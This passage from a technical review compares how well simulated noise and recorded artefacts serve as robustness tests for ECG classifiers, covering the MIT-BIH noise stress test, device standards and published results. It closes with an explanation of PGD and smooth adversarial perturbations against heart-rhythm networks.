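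Uniform noise models quantisation very well. Quantisation is the rounding that occurs when a recorder stores a voltage in fixed steps. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the standard model, in which rounding to steps of size Δ adds an error spread evenly from −Δ/2 to +Δ/2. A recorder with steps of 5 µV therefore adds uniform noise with ε = 2.5 µV. This is about a fiftieth of the 0.13 mV allowed in Ma and Liang's heartbeat test, so the error that uniform noise models best is too small to cause problems for a classifier.

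Uniform noise partly resembles EMG interference. Both are irregular and broadband, but uniform noise has no bursts, and at 500 samples a second it has 8% of its power below 20 Hz, where steady muscle noise has little and tremor has a great deal. Uniform noise differs from power-line interference, baseline wander and electrode motion artefacts in nearly every column of the table. It cannot simulate lost electrode contact, because it only adds to the heart's signal and lost contact replaces that signal.

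### Why the shape of the noise matters to a classifier

The simplest classifier multiplies each sample by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Noise changes the total by the weighted sum of the noise samples. For independent uniform noise, the variance of this change is ε²/3 times the sum of the squared weights, regardless of their order. When the noise samples are correlated, the order of the weights matters a great deal.

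A classifier might judge the ST segment by averaging 25 samples (50 ms at 500 samples a second). Uniform noise shifts this average by about 0.12ε, while a 0.25 Hz drift of equal power shifts it by 0.58ε. If the classifier instead subtracts the average of 25 samples centred 0.2 seconds earlier, just before the QRS complex, as a doctor would, the drift shifts the result by 0.18ε and uniform noise by 0.16ε. This small change removes almost all of the difference, so one cannot rank noises by harmfulness without knowing the classifier.

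Franceschi and colleagues proved a general version of this for Gaussian noise with any correlation pattern. The amount of noise a linear classifier tolerates equals the input's distance from the decision boundary times a factor that shrinks as the noise lines up with the weights. They extended the result to neural networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. They also argued that the correlation pattern should make little difference for typical weights, which they modelled as a random direction.

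That last step is the weak point for ECGs. A trained network's weights are far from random because they are concentrated on the frequencies and moments at which heartbeats carry information. Franceschi and colleagues met a similar problem with images. When they added noise only to nearly white pixels, the network's tolerance sometimes exceeded their upper bound. They attributed this to white pixels often forming the background, which meant that the noise was not independent of the directions the classifier used.

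### Gaussian noise, band-limited noise and sinusoids

Gaussian noise draws its values from a bell curve. When the samples are independent, it is white, with the same flat spectrum as uniform noise, but it has more extreme values. In a lead of 5,000 samples, about 13 Gaussian values exceed three times the RMS value, while uniform noise never exceeds 1.73 times. Gaussian noise has no strict limit ε, so researchers specify its standard deviation or the SNR. The two kinds of noise have nearly the same effect inside a network, because a weighted sum of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve whatever the distribution of each value. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is roughly equivalent to uniform noise with ε = 0.35.

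Band-limited noise is white noise filtered to a chosen frequency range, which corrects the spectrum but not the other mismatches with recording noise. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) imitates EMG interference with white noise filtered to 20–250 Hz. The paper's network takes signals at 250 samples a second, which cannot contain frequencies above 125 Hz, so the noise that reaches it covers at most 20–125 Hz, or 84% of the available range. This is close to white noise without the lowest frequencies. Those frequencies contain most of the P wave, the T wave and the QRS complex, so the filtered noise may be less disruptive than white noise of equal power.

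Sinusoids model power-line interference well because mains voltage is close to a sine wave. Li, Wei and colleagues used a 50 Hz sine wave with a random starting point. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, also added harmonics. Sinusoids below 0.3 Hz can model baseline wander. They imitate quiet breathing well enough but miss the sudden shifts caused by a cough or a change of posture. A high-pass filter also removes these sinusoids almost perfectly. None of these methods produces an electrode motion artefact, whose irregular shape is hard to write as a formula.

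### Ten models under white noise, drift and missing leads

If white noise were a good stand-in, models that cope well with it should also cope well with structured noise. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested their own model and nine others on ten-second, twelve-lead recordings. They first removed frequencies below 0.5 Hz and scaled each lead to a standard deviation of 1. To the test recordings only, they then applied one of three changes:

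- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, independent in each lead
- a 0.2 Hz sine wave of height 1, identical in all leads
- the replacement of two randomly chosen leads with zeros

These are the macro F1 scores, in percent, on PTB-XL, a large clinical dataset that Jia and colleagues sorted into five diagnostic groups:

| Model | Type | Clean | Gaussian noise | Drift | Two leads missing |
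|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Network with separate diagnostic pathways | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| ResNet1D | Convolutional | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| ConceptBottleneck | Predicts via medical concepts | 72.0 | 71.5 | 42.7 | 63.5 |
| Inception1D | Convolutional | 71.9 | 70.9 | 45.8 | 63.5 |
| FCN | Convolutional | 71.9 | 71.8 | 27.6 | 62.1 |
| ECGFounder | Pretrained on over ten million recordings | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
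| Transformer1D | Attention-based | 70.3 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 66.2 |
| MAE | Pretrained without labels | 68.9 | 68.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| HeartLang | Pretrained on 800,035 recordings | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |
| SimCLR | Pretrained without labels | 67.7 | 67.7 | 56.6 | 63.6 |

Nine of the ten models lost no more than 1.2 points under Gaussian noise. ECGFounder lost 3.3 points, yet it lost the least of all under drift. FCN's score barely changed under Gaussian noise but fell 44 points under drift. The rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones, is 0.92 between the clean scores and the scores under Gaussian noise, and −0.22 between the scores under Gaussian noise and those under drift. On this dataset, the Gaussian noise test mostly repeated the clean ranking and was not useful for predicting how models would perform under drift.

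Results on the other two datasets are more mixed. The rank correlation between scores under Gaussian noise and scores under drift is 0.60 on CPSC2018 and 0.85 on Georgia, a set of 8,413 recordings from the United States. On Georgia, clean scores have almost no correlation with the drift ranking (−0.05), so the white-noise test added information there. These figures come from ten models, and some models' drift scores varied by 7 to 10 points between training runs.

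The drift in this experiment also had 12.5 times the power of the noise. The Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a power of 0.04 and an SNR of 14 dB, while the sine wave used for the drift has a power of 0.5 and an SNR of 3 dB. The drift's greater power therefore accounts for part of the difference between the two columns.

Jia and colleagues point out that they added the drift after the high-pass filter that would normally remove it. The networks' training data contained almost nothing at 0.2 Hz, and the drift column shows what happens without that filter. No set of electrodes could produce exactly this drift, because lead aVR is minus the average of leads I and II and must fall when both rise. The zeroed leads are also artificial. Only 15 of the 66 possible pairs consist of two chest leads, which two loose electrodes could flatten without affecting the other leads.

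### Noise and drift of equal power

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Gaussian noise and baseline wander at equal power. Its system classifies every beat in a ten-second segment with a language model that takes as input the signal, a picture of the trace and measurements from separate tools. The test used 400 segments from the MIT-BIH database, containing 5,374 beats, and passed each noisy signal through the entire system, including its filters. The table gives the macro F1 score, which was 0.561 on the clean segments.

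| SNR | Gaussian noise | Baseline wander |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 0.553 | 0.563 |
| 18 dB | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| 12 dB | 0.541 | 0.548 |
| 6 dB | 0.487 | 0.541 |

Here white Gaussian noise did more harm than drift, the opposite of the result on PTB-XL. Li, Fang and colleagues attribute this to a median filter that removes slow drift before classification. At 6 dB the noise lowered the F1 score for ventricular beats from 0.848 to 0.755, but the score for normal beats fell only from 0.916 to 0.899. Ventricular beats stand out by their shape, which noise hides more than it hides their timing.

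Li, Fang and colleagues kept the R peaks at their clean positions, so the experiment did not test errors that arise when noise misleads the peak detector. In a separate test they inserted false R peaks between real beats. The system labelled 63% of these false peaks as arrhythmic, mostly as ventricular beats, and the F1 score for premature supraventricular beats elsewhere in the segments fell by 0.30. Tugging on an electrode can create such a peak, but moderate white noise is much less likely to. White noise is therefore a particularly poor substitute for electrode motion artefacts in any system that first looks for R peaks.

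### Comparisons that mix white, recorded and simulated noise

Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested their classifier, UAMAC, under both white noise and recorded noise in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*. UAMAC combines one network that processes a heartbeat as a trace with another that processes it as an image. Its accuracy on clean beats was 98.8% on the MIT-BIH data and 99.5% on INCART, a Russian arrhythmia database. They compared their method of combining the networks with two simpler ones, first under white Gaussian noise, which they chose because it is easy to control, and then under recorded baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion, each at SNRs from 15 down to 0 dB.

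Their method performed best under all four kinds of noise, so testing with white noise led to the same choice as testing with recorded noise. This is weak support for using white noise as a stand-in, because the three methods compared share the same two networks and differ only in the final step. The ten models that Jia and colleagues tested differ much more, and which one performed best changed with the noise.

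Li, Wei and colleagues tested their atrial fibrillation detector, DCGCNet, with simulated drift, hum and EMG interference, and it outperformed another detector under all three. Detecting this arrhythmia depends largely on irregular gaps between R peaks, which are the last feature of the trace to disappear under noise. The result is therefore little evidence of robustness for diagnoses that need the P wave or the ST segment.

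They set the strength of each artefact by the ratio of its amplitude to that of the ECG, and treated a ratio of 0.32 as an SNR of 10 dB. The conversion holds only if both waveforms have the same shape. For example, consider an ECG scaled to 0–1 with a variance of 0.03, and noise with a peak-to-peak amplitude of 0.32. If the noise is a sine wave, as for hum, its power is 0.0128 and the SNR is 3.7 dB. Uniform noise gives 5.5 dB. Gaussian noise, used here for muscle noise, gives about 10 dB if its peak-to-peak amplitude is taken as six standard deviations. At the same amplitude ratio, the hum in this example has more than four times the power of the muscle noise.

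The choice of scale may explain a disagreement between the group's two papers. For several versions of DCGCNet at a ratio of 0.333 on CPSC2018, EMG interference did the most damage, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.95, compared with 0.94–0.97 under drift and 0.95–0.97 under hum. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* instead tested the earlier detector with hum and EMG interference at stated SNRs, and performance fell faster under hum than under EMG interference. The detectors also differ in design and training data, so the scale is only one possible cause.

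## Stress tests with recorded noise

Simulated noise doesn't reproduce the irregular jumps caused by a slipping electrode, so engineers at MIT recorded real artefacts and added them to clean ECGs. Moody (1983) wrote *nst*, the program that adds the noise, and Moody, Muldrow and Mark presented the method in 1984 as the noise stress test, which researchers still use.

PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* explains why the engineers added noise instead of collecting noisy recordings. No collection is large enough to contain every combination of heartbeat and artefact, and when software misreads a naturally noisy trace, it is hard to tell whether the noise caused the error. With added noise, an engineer can run the software on the same heartbeats with and without the artefact, and raise the noise step by step to find the lowest SNR at which the software still performs acceptably.

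### The noise recordings and the test records

The engineers recorded the noise from physically active volunteers, using standard electrodes and a portable recorder. They placed the electrodes on the limbs, in positions where the heartbeat did not show in the trace. The heart's voltage varies little along a single limb, so two electrodes on the same arm record almost no heartbeat but still pick up muscle activity and movement.

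Moody and colleagues then selected stretches in which one artefact dominated and assembled them into three half-hour records, each with two channels:

- **bw** contains mainly baseline wander.
- **ma** contains mainly muscle artefact (EMG interference).
- **em** contains mainly electrode motion artefact, with significant amounts of baseline wander and muscle noise.

PhysioNet reports that comparisons of the signals and their power spectra show no difference between noise from limb muscles and noise from the chest muscles that disturb an ordinary ECG.

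The MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database contains these three records and twelve noisy ECGs. Moody made the noisy ECGs from two clean half-hour recordings in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, numbers 118 and 119, by adding the em noise to each at 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. The first five minutes stay clean so that software can adapt to the patient. After that, two minutes with noise alternate with two minutes without, which shows how quickly the software recovers. The reference labels are copied from the clean recordings, so they remain correct even where, as PhysioNet notes, the noise makes the trace unreadable to the eye. A classifier's errors at −6 dB may therefore reflect missing information that no classifier could recover.

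Noise covers about 13 of the 25 minutes after the learning period. If a program finds every beat in the clean segments and 80% of the beats in the noisy ones, its score for the whole period is about 90%. A score for a whole record therefore understates how much the noise reduces accuracy.

### How the program sets the noise level

The user chooses an SNR, and *nst* converts it into a gain, the factor by which it multiplies every noise sample. The program's manual page, PhysioNet's *nst*, sets out the calculation, which the program repeats for each channel:

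1. Find the height of each of the first 300 normal QRS complexes, from the lowest to the highest point within 50 ms of the labelled position.
2. Discard the largest 5% and the smallest 5% of these heights, and average the rest to get the typical height A.
3. Set the signal power to S = A²/8, the power of a sine wave that measures A from trough to peak.
4. Cut the first 300 seconds of the noise record into one-second pieces. In each piece, subtract the mean and calculate the RMS value of the remainder.
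5. Discard the largest 5% and the smallest 5% of these RMS values, and average the rest to get n. The noise power is N = n².
6. Find the gain a for which 10 × log₁₀(S ÷ a²N) equals the chosen SNR.

The solution is:

a = A ÷ (√8 × n) × 10^(−SNR/20)

Suppose the QRS complexes measure 1.3 mV peak to peak and the noise record has an RMS value n of 0.5 mV. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB, the gain is 0.46, so the added noise has an RMS value of 0.23 mV. The program adds the scaled noise to the ECG sample by sample. It also shifts the trace up or down whenever the noise starts or stops, to avoid an artificial step.

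The usual average over the whole trace would give a different answer. PhysioNet rejects it because it depends on the heart rate: a faster heart packs more QRS complexes into each minute, which raises the average power without making any one complex easier to find. (The manual gives the power as proportional to the square of the heart rate. For beats of fixed shape it is proportional to the rate itself, so a doubled rate adds 3 dB.)

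For a trace that spans 1.3 mV and has a variance of 0.03 after scaling to the range 0 to 1, the average power is 0.051 mV², while the QRS formula gives 0.211 mV², about four times as much. The table shows how much noise each definition of signal power allows at the same stated SNR.

| Stated SNR | Noise RMS, signal power from QRS height | Noise RMS, signal power from the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
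| 24 dB | 0.03 mV | 0.01 mV |
| 18 dB | 0.06 mV | 0.03 mV |
| 12 dB | 0.12 mV | 0.06 mV |
| 6 dB | 0.23 mV | 0.11 mV |
| 0 dB | 0.46 mV | 0.23 mV |
| −6 dB | 0.92 mV | 0.45 mV |

For this trace, the noise is as strong at 6 dB on PhysioNet's scale as at 0 dB on the other. At 12 dB on PhysioNet's scale, the RMS value of the noise already matches the height of a small P wave. Ma and Liang's strongest uniform noise for single heartbeats has an RMS value of 0.075 mV, or about 16 dB on PhysioNet's scale, which is milder than four of the six levels in the noise database.

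The calculation of noise power subtracts the mean of each second, which removes most of any slow drift. PhysioNet intends this, since drift rarely troubles software that looks for QRS complexes. For pure breathing drift at 0.25 Hz, less than a fifth of the power remains. To reach a measured SNR of 6 dB, the program would have to add a drift of more than 1.5 mV from trough to peak, taller than the QRS complexes in the example. Reaching the same stated SNR therefore takes far more drift than muscle noise. This suits a test of QRS detection, but it could mislead anyone who compares the effects of the two artefacts on the ST segment.

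Because the measurement discards the largest 5% of the RMS values, jolts from electrode motion, however large, have almost no effect on the measured noise power if they fill fewer than 15 of the 300 seconds.

Moody's code also reads the ECG and the noise record in parallel, starting from the first sample of each. It calculates the gain from the first five minutes of the noise record, but the standard schedule adds no noise during those minutes. The added noise therefore comes from later in the record, where its strength may differ.

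The database's creators also had trouble with SNR labels. By the current definition, the SNRs of the two channels in each first-edition record differ by 5 to 7 dB. Record 118_12, for example, has 4.2 dB in one channel and −1.2 dB in the other. PhysioNet keeps the first-edition files in a separate folder for anyone who wants to repeat an old experiment.

### What device standards require

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an industry standards body, publishes the main US guide to testing arrhythmia software, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (1998), known as EC57. The current edition (AAMI, 2012) was reaffirmed in 2020. The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted nearly the same procedure in its standard for portable recorders, 60601-2-47 (IEC, 2012).

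Under both the 1998 text and the IEC standard, a manufacturer must run its software on all twelve noisy ECGs and report the results for each. The three noise-only records are not for use in standard tests. The required figures are:

- the share of true beats that the software finds, and the share of its detections that are true beats
- the same two figures for ventricular ectopic beats, and the rate of false ventricular detections
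- the error in heart rate
- the total time for which the software suspended its analysis, and the share of beats it missed as a result

The last item prevents manufacturers from earning a high score by switching the software off whenever the trace becomes difficult. The IEC also requires manufacturers who claim to detect supraventricular ectopic beats to test that detection on the noise database, but its table of required statistics does not include the results of that test.

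Neither document sets a pass mark. AAMI describes EC57 as a set of recommendations for testing, not a performance standard. It warns that the databases lack a representative sample of the artefacts that occur in clinics, and that the results "should be regarded as uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings". The standard noise test covers only two patients and one noise record, and it mainly measures whether software can find beats and recognise ventricular ones. The test would have to be modified for a network that assigns one of nine diagnoses to a twelve-lead recording.

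Rhythm helps in finding beats in noisy recordings. Soumma, Arefeen and Ghasemzadeh (2026) added electrode motion noise at six levels from −2 to 12 dB and ran three R-peak detectors on the result. Their method, ARTA, then picks the sequence of candidate peaks that forms the most plausible rhythm. Its average error in heart rate was 1.8 beats a minute, 54% below that of the best single detector, and its advantage was greatest under the heaviest noise. A classifier that receives one heartbeat at a time cannot use rhythm in this way.

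Hospital electrocardiographs come under a different standard, IEC 60601-2-25 (IEC, 2011), which mostly limits the noise that the machine itself adds. When the inputs are joined through a circuit that imitates skin, the trace may vary by no more than 30 µV from lowest to highest point, about the thickness of the printed line. Ma and Liang's strongest standard noise for CPSC2018 spans about 20 µV, which would fit within this limit.

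The 60601-2-25 standard also limits mains interference, and it limits the distortion a mains filter may cause in a test ECG to 50 µV. For software that measures wave durations, it sets accuracy limits on artificial ECGs and on 100 real ones. An older IEC standard, 60601-2-51, required tests of these measurements under noise. When the IEC merged the two standards in 2011, it dropped that requirement because the working group thought it had limited value. *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a review by engineers from two ECG manufacturers, reports that the working group has since changed its mind. The review describes a draft replacement, 80601-2-86, that restores the noise tests, again without pass marks.

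### Neural networks tested with the recorded noise

The standards predate most neural networks for diagnosis, so researchers had to design their own tests for these networks. Venton and colleagues used 2,678 recordings from the CPSC2018 collection: 976 with atrial fibrillation, 918 normal and 784 with ST depression. They chose atrial fibrillation to represent disorders of rhythm and ST depression to represent disorders of waveform shape.

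They first filtered all the recordings to remove as much existing noise as possible. They then used the noise database to make four noisy versions of each recording, with baseline wander, electrode motion, muscle noise, and the sum of all three. They picked a random segment of noise and a random SNR between 5 and 10 dB for each recording. They describe calculating the SNR from the clean signal and the noise, not from QRS height. If they averaged over the whole trace, their range corresponds to about 11–16 dB on PhysioNet's scale.

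The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. Venton and colleagues retrained only its last layer, and they turned lead II of each ECG into one of two kinds of picture:

- A **scalogram** shows how strongly each frequency is present at each moment.
- An **attractor** plots each value of the trace against earlier values. Each heartbeat traces a loop, and the picture shows how densely the loops cover each spot. It preserves the shape of the beat but discards the heart rate and most baseline wander.

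They measured performance by the macro F1 score, averaged over five different splits of the data:

| Training data | Test data | Attractor | Scalogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Combined noise | Combined noise | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Clean | Baseline wander | Loss below 0.04 | Loss below 0.04 |
| Clean | Electrode motion, muscle or combined noise | Loss of up to about 0.2 | Loss of about 0.1 |
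| Combined noise | Clean | Loss below 0.05 | Loss below 0.05 |

The attractor results suggest that noise lowered scores mostly because the network had not seen it in training. The score of a network trained on clean pictures fell by up to 0.18 under noise, while a network trained on noisy pictures scored only 0.05 below the clean result. The noisy pictures therefore still contained most of the diagnostic information, but the clean-trained network had not learned to use it. Noise lowered its score most on the normal class.

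Venton and colleagues concluded that developers should train on clean data if they know that all future recordings will go through the same filters, and on noisy data otherwise. They also cautioned that the results depend heavily on the choice of network. AlexNet, an older network, sometimes scored higher on noisy scalograms than on clean ones.

We cannot use this experiment to rank the artefacts by harm, because Venton and colleagues calculated one scaling factor for the combined noise and also applied it to each type alone. Each type was therefore usually weaker than the combination. If the three types had equal power and were uncorrelated, each would have an SNR 4.8 dB higher than the combined noise. If their power was unequal, the weakest type would have the highest SNR. Baseline wander may have looked harmless partly because little of it was present. Other possible explanations are that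 attractors discard drift and that some recordings were too short to contain much of it.

Venton and colleagues also misidentify the database's ma record as "motion artefact", when it contains muscle artefact. Their conclusion that "electrode movement and motion artefacts" do the most harm therefore refers to electrode motion and muscle noise. The mistake does not affect their scores, but it could easily lead readers to think that muscle noise was never tested.

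Venton and colleagues also thought that adversarial perturbations too small for people to see would probably have little effect on the pictures made from the trace, which might protect a classifier from attack. But they tested only random segments of recorded noise, and an attacker who knew how the pictures were made could search for changes to the trace that alter them.

### Recorded noise and filtered-out noise

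Venton and Aston, in *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise* (2021), asked whether the source of the noise matters. They used the same 2,678 recordings and the same network, with scalograms only. One set of noisy ECGs contained noise from the MIT-BIH database. For the other, they took what their filters removed from each recording, amplified it and added it back. They used SNRs of 10–15, 5–10 and 0–5 dB. The original recordings averaged 18.5 dB, so the filtered-out noise needed amplifying about six times to reach the middle of the noisiest range.

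The network trained on clean data had an F1 score of about 0.5 on the noisiest test set with recorded noise, about 0.3 lower than on the cleanest. Guessing among three equally common classes would score about 0.33. With filtered-out noise, the network's score fell by only about 0.1 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8.

Venton and Aston offer two explanations. The filters may have left traces of the original noise in the "clean" recordings, exposing the network to it during training. The noises also come from different settings, the database noise from people moving about with portable recorders and the filtered-out noise from hospital recordings.

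A third explanation is that, at the same SNR, the filtered-out noise was probably an easier test than recorded muscle and electrode noise. The filters remove slow drift, mains hum and frequencies above 150 Hz, which lie mostly outside the band of the heartbeat. Because a scalogram separates frequencies, amplifying this noise leaves the P wave, QRS complex and T wave largely intact. Recorded muscle and electrode noise falls inside the heartbeat's band.

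Training on noise protected the network only against the kind of noise it had trained on. The network trained on the noisiest recorded noise scored about equally well at every level of recorded noise, but on filtered-out noise its scores fell much as the clean network's did. Likewise, the network trained on filtered-out noise held up on that noise but not on recorded noise, and it also performed worse on clean recordings. The best result came from training and testing on clean data, but Venton and Aston warn that filtering every future recording could itself alter ST depression, one of the three diagnoses in the test.

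### Limits of the recorded noise

The database holds only half an hour of each artefact. Venton and colleagues drew random segments of the combined noise for 2,678 recordings of at least 8 seconds each, almost six hours in total. Three quarters of the recordings went into training, enough to cover the half hour almost nine times, so nearly every stretch of noise in the test recordings had also appeared in training. A network that scores well under these conditions may have learned to ignore those particular recordings of noise, and its score may not carry over to another patient's muscles or another brand of electrode. Setting aside separate stretches of noise for testing would reduce this problem, but they would still come from the same few volunteers and the same equipment.

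*A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings for robust algorithm testing* (Galeotti and Scully, 2018) proposes a way to collect more noise. A healthy person wears the device under test while moving about. Software aligns the heartbeats in time, computes the median beat and subtracts it from each heartbeat. The remainder is an estimate of the noise, recorded with that device's own electrodes and on any lead.

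To check the method, Galeotti and Scully added electrode motion and muscle noise from the MIT-BIH database to simulated ECGs at −6 to 20 dB and compared the extracted noise with what they had added. The median error in power was below 10% in both the 0.5–5 Hz and 5–25 Hz bands, and the RMS error stayed below 0.5 normalised units. If one unit is the standard deviation of the noise, the error could have up to a quarter of the noise's power, so the method may reproduce the noise's spectrum better than its exact shape. Real heartbeats also vary more than simulated ones, and the subtraction would leave this variation in the noise estimate.

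Twelve-lead recordings are also a problem because the database has only two channels of noise. When an ECG has more leads than the noise record has channels, *nst* uses the channels in turn. With the leads in their usual order, leads I, III, aVL, V1, V3 and V5 all receive the first channel, each multiplied by its own gain. A network could subtract one of these leads from another and cancel much of the noise, which it could not do with six separately disturbed electrodes. Noise added this way also breaks the rule linking leads I, II and III, as independent uniform noise does. Venton and colleagues used a version of the noise that other researchers had adapted to twelve leads, but their networks took only lead II as input, so neither study tests how the noise affects a twelve-lead classifier.

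The separate gains also give every lead the same SNR, so a lead with small QRS complexes receives proportionally less noise. Noise from a loose right-arm electrode does not scale with QRS size. PhysioNet recommends that tests of multichannel software include records in which some channels are noisier than others. Creating them requires a custom noise schedule.

Recorded noise, like uniform noise, cannot reproduce lost electrode contact or saturation, because the test only adds to the heart's signal. PhysioNet acknowledges that not all noise is additive but argues that most of the troublesome noise is. The assumption starts to fail in the database itself at 0 and −6 dB, where the sum of ECG and noise sometimes exceeded the 12-bit range of the usual file format. Moody stored those records in a wider format, but a recorder limited to 12 bits would have cut off the peaks.

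The test also makes the noise independent of the patient's condition. In daily life, exertion causes muscle and electrode noise while it speeds up the heart and, in some patients, reduces the blood supply to the heart muscle. The noisiest recordings may therefore also contain the most abnormalities to diagnose. Adding random segments of noise to resting ECGs never tests a classifier on that combination.

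## Why worst-case perturbations are a different test

Researchers use the classifier's weights to compute an adversarial perturbation, but they choose uniform noise and recorded artefacts without reference to the classifier. Both tests can use the same noise level ε, yet a classifier may tolerate random noise more than a hundred times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation that makes it misclassify the signal.

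### How PGD finds a harmful change

Projected gradient descent (PGD) reuses the calculation that trains a network. During training, a computer works out how the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct answer, would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss depends on each sample of the signal, and adjusts the signal to raise the loss:

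1. Start from the clean signal.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each sample whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Add a small step α to every sample with a positive gradient, and subtract α from every sample with a negative one.
4. If any sample now differs from its clean value by more than ε, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then classify the result.

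Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each sample separately. The most harmful small change therefore alters every sample by the full amount allowed, even where the gradient is small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, while PGD takes many smaller steps because a network's gradient changes as the signal changes.

According to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, PGD is the most common search under a per-sample limit. Ma and Liang give 100 as the usual number of steps for measuring robustness and 0.01 as the default step size. At ε = 0.1, a sample can reach its limit in ten steps, which leaves 90 for corrections.

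PGD needs the network's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute network on the target's outputs and compute perturbations on the substitute to use against the target, but this works only if the two networks are similar. Ma and Liang assume full access to the weights because they want to measure the worst case.

The search can also miss harmful changes that exist. Some networks have gradients close to zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and finds nothing. An exact calculation would show whether harmful changes exist, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it in reasonable time for large networks. Ford and colleagues suggest testing with Gaussian noise as a check that takes little compute. They tested several published defences for image classifiers that other researchers had already shown to cause vanishing gradients, and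 found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Random noise needs no gradient, so a defence that helps against PGD but not against noise is suspect.

### Smooth perturbations for ECGs

A PGD perturbation shifts most samples to the upper or lower limit of the allowed change. In a photograph this looks like faint grain, but in an ECG it appears as small square waves, which no heart or electrode produces. For this reason, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) developed a smoother attack in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts single-lead recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. They used 8,528 recordings from a 2017 PhysioNet competition, each 9 to about 60 seconds long, and kept a tenth for testing. The network's accuracy on unperturbed recordings was 88%.

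Their method smooths the perturbation by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. It uses five bell-shaped sets of weights, 5 to 19 samples wide, and averages the five results. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would weaken it, so they ran 40 more PGD steps, adjusting the unsmoothed values but calculating the loss with the smoothed ones. The weights in each set add up to 1, so the smoothed perturbation never exceeds the limit, which was 10 in the units of the recordings. This is probably 10 µV, or a hundredth of the height of a typical QRS complex.

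The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the researchers searched for changes that made the network classify them as normal, an error that could leave a patient untreated and at risk of stroke.

Two clinicians then compared original and altered recordings and judged, on average, that 246.5 of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. When asked to pick out the altered recording, they identified 95% of the ordinary PGD examples but only 62% of the smooth ones; guessing would give about 50%. These results support the assumption that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, though they rest on the judgement of two people.

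Han and colleagues also tested whether the altered recordings were isolated cases. They added Gaussian noise to one of them 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and the network misclassified all 1,000. The noise produced further adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. Joining the left part of one example to the right part of another also produced adversarial examples. The smoothing cut the added noise to about 30% of its original size, so this was a mild test. It still shows that misclassified signals fill a broad region close to the clean signal, which raises the question of why random noise so seldom reaches it.

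### The gap for a linear classifier

A classifier that adds up weighted samples answers the question. With d samples, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant b, its answer is right as long as this score is positive:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Adding a change δ to the signal shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_d δ_d. No δ may exceed ε in size, so the worst choice moves each sample by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Every term then has the same sign:

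worst-case shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

Under uniform noise, each term is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and most of the shifts cancel. The typical size of the shift is the square root of its variance, which is ε²/3 times the sum of the squared weights:

typical noise shift = ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) ÷ √3 = ε‖w‖₂ ÷ √3

If all the weights have the same size, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to d and the noise shift in proportion to √d. Their ratio is √(3d).

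Suppose a linear classifier with weights of +1 or −1 gives a heartbeat of 187 samples a score of 1, and each sample can change by at most ε = 0.01. The worst-case change lowers the score by 1.87, which makes the classification wrong. Uniform noise within the same limit typically shifts the score by about 0.08, and fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred billion would be misclassified. A test on a million noisy copies would therefore almost certainly find no errors.

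The ratio depends on how the weights are distributed:

| Weights | Worst-case shift ÷ typical noise shift | d = 187 (one heartbeat) | d = 270,336 (padded CPSC2018 recording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one sample | √3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Random direction | about 1.38√d | 19 | 720 |
| Equal size | √(3d) | 24 | 900 |

Only samples that influence the score count towards d. A classifier that averages 25 samples of the ST segment has a ratio of about 9 however long the recording is. The network that Ma and Liang used for CPSC2018 ignores padding, so the median recording of 12 seconds has about 48,000 useful samples, and the largest possible ratio is about 380. In the heartbeat data, a worst-case search with no extra restriction can also alter the padding, where electrodes cannot add noise.

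Many neural networks are built from common components that make their scores exactly linear around any given input, with weights w that depend on the input. A change small enough to leave these weights nearly the same shifts the score of the correct class by at most ε‖w‖₁. Ma and Liang's training method penalises this quantity.

### Theorems for random noise

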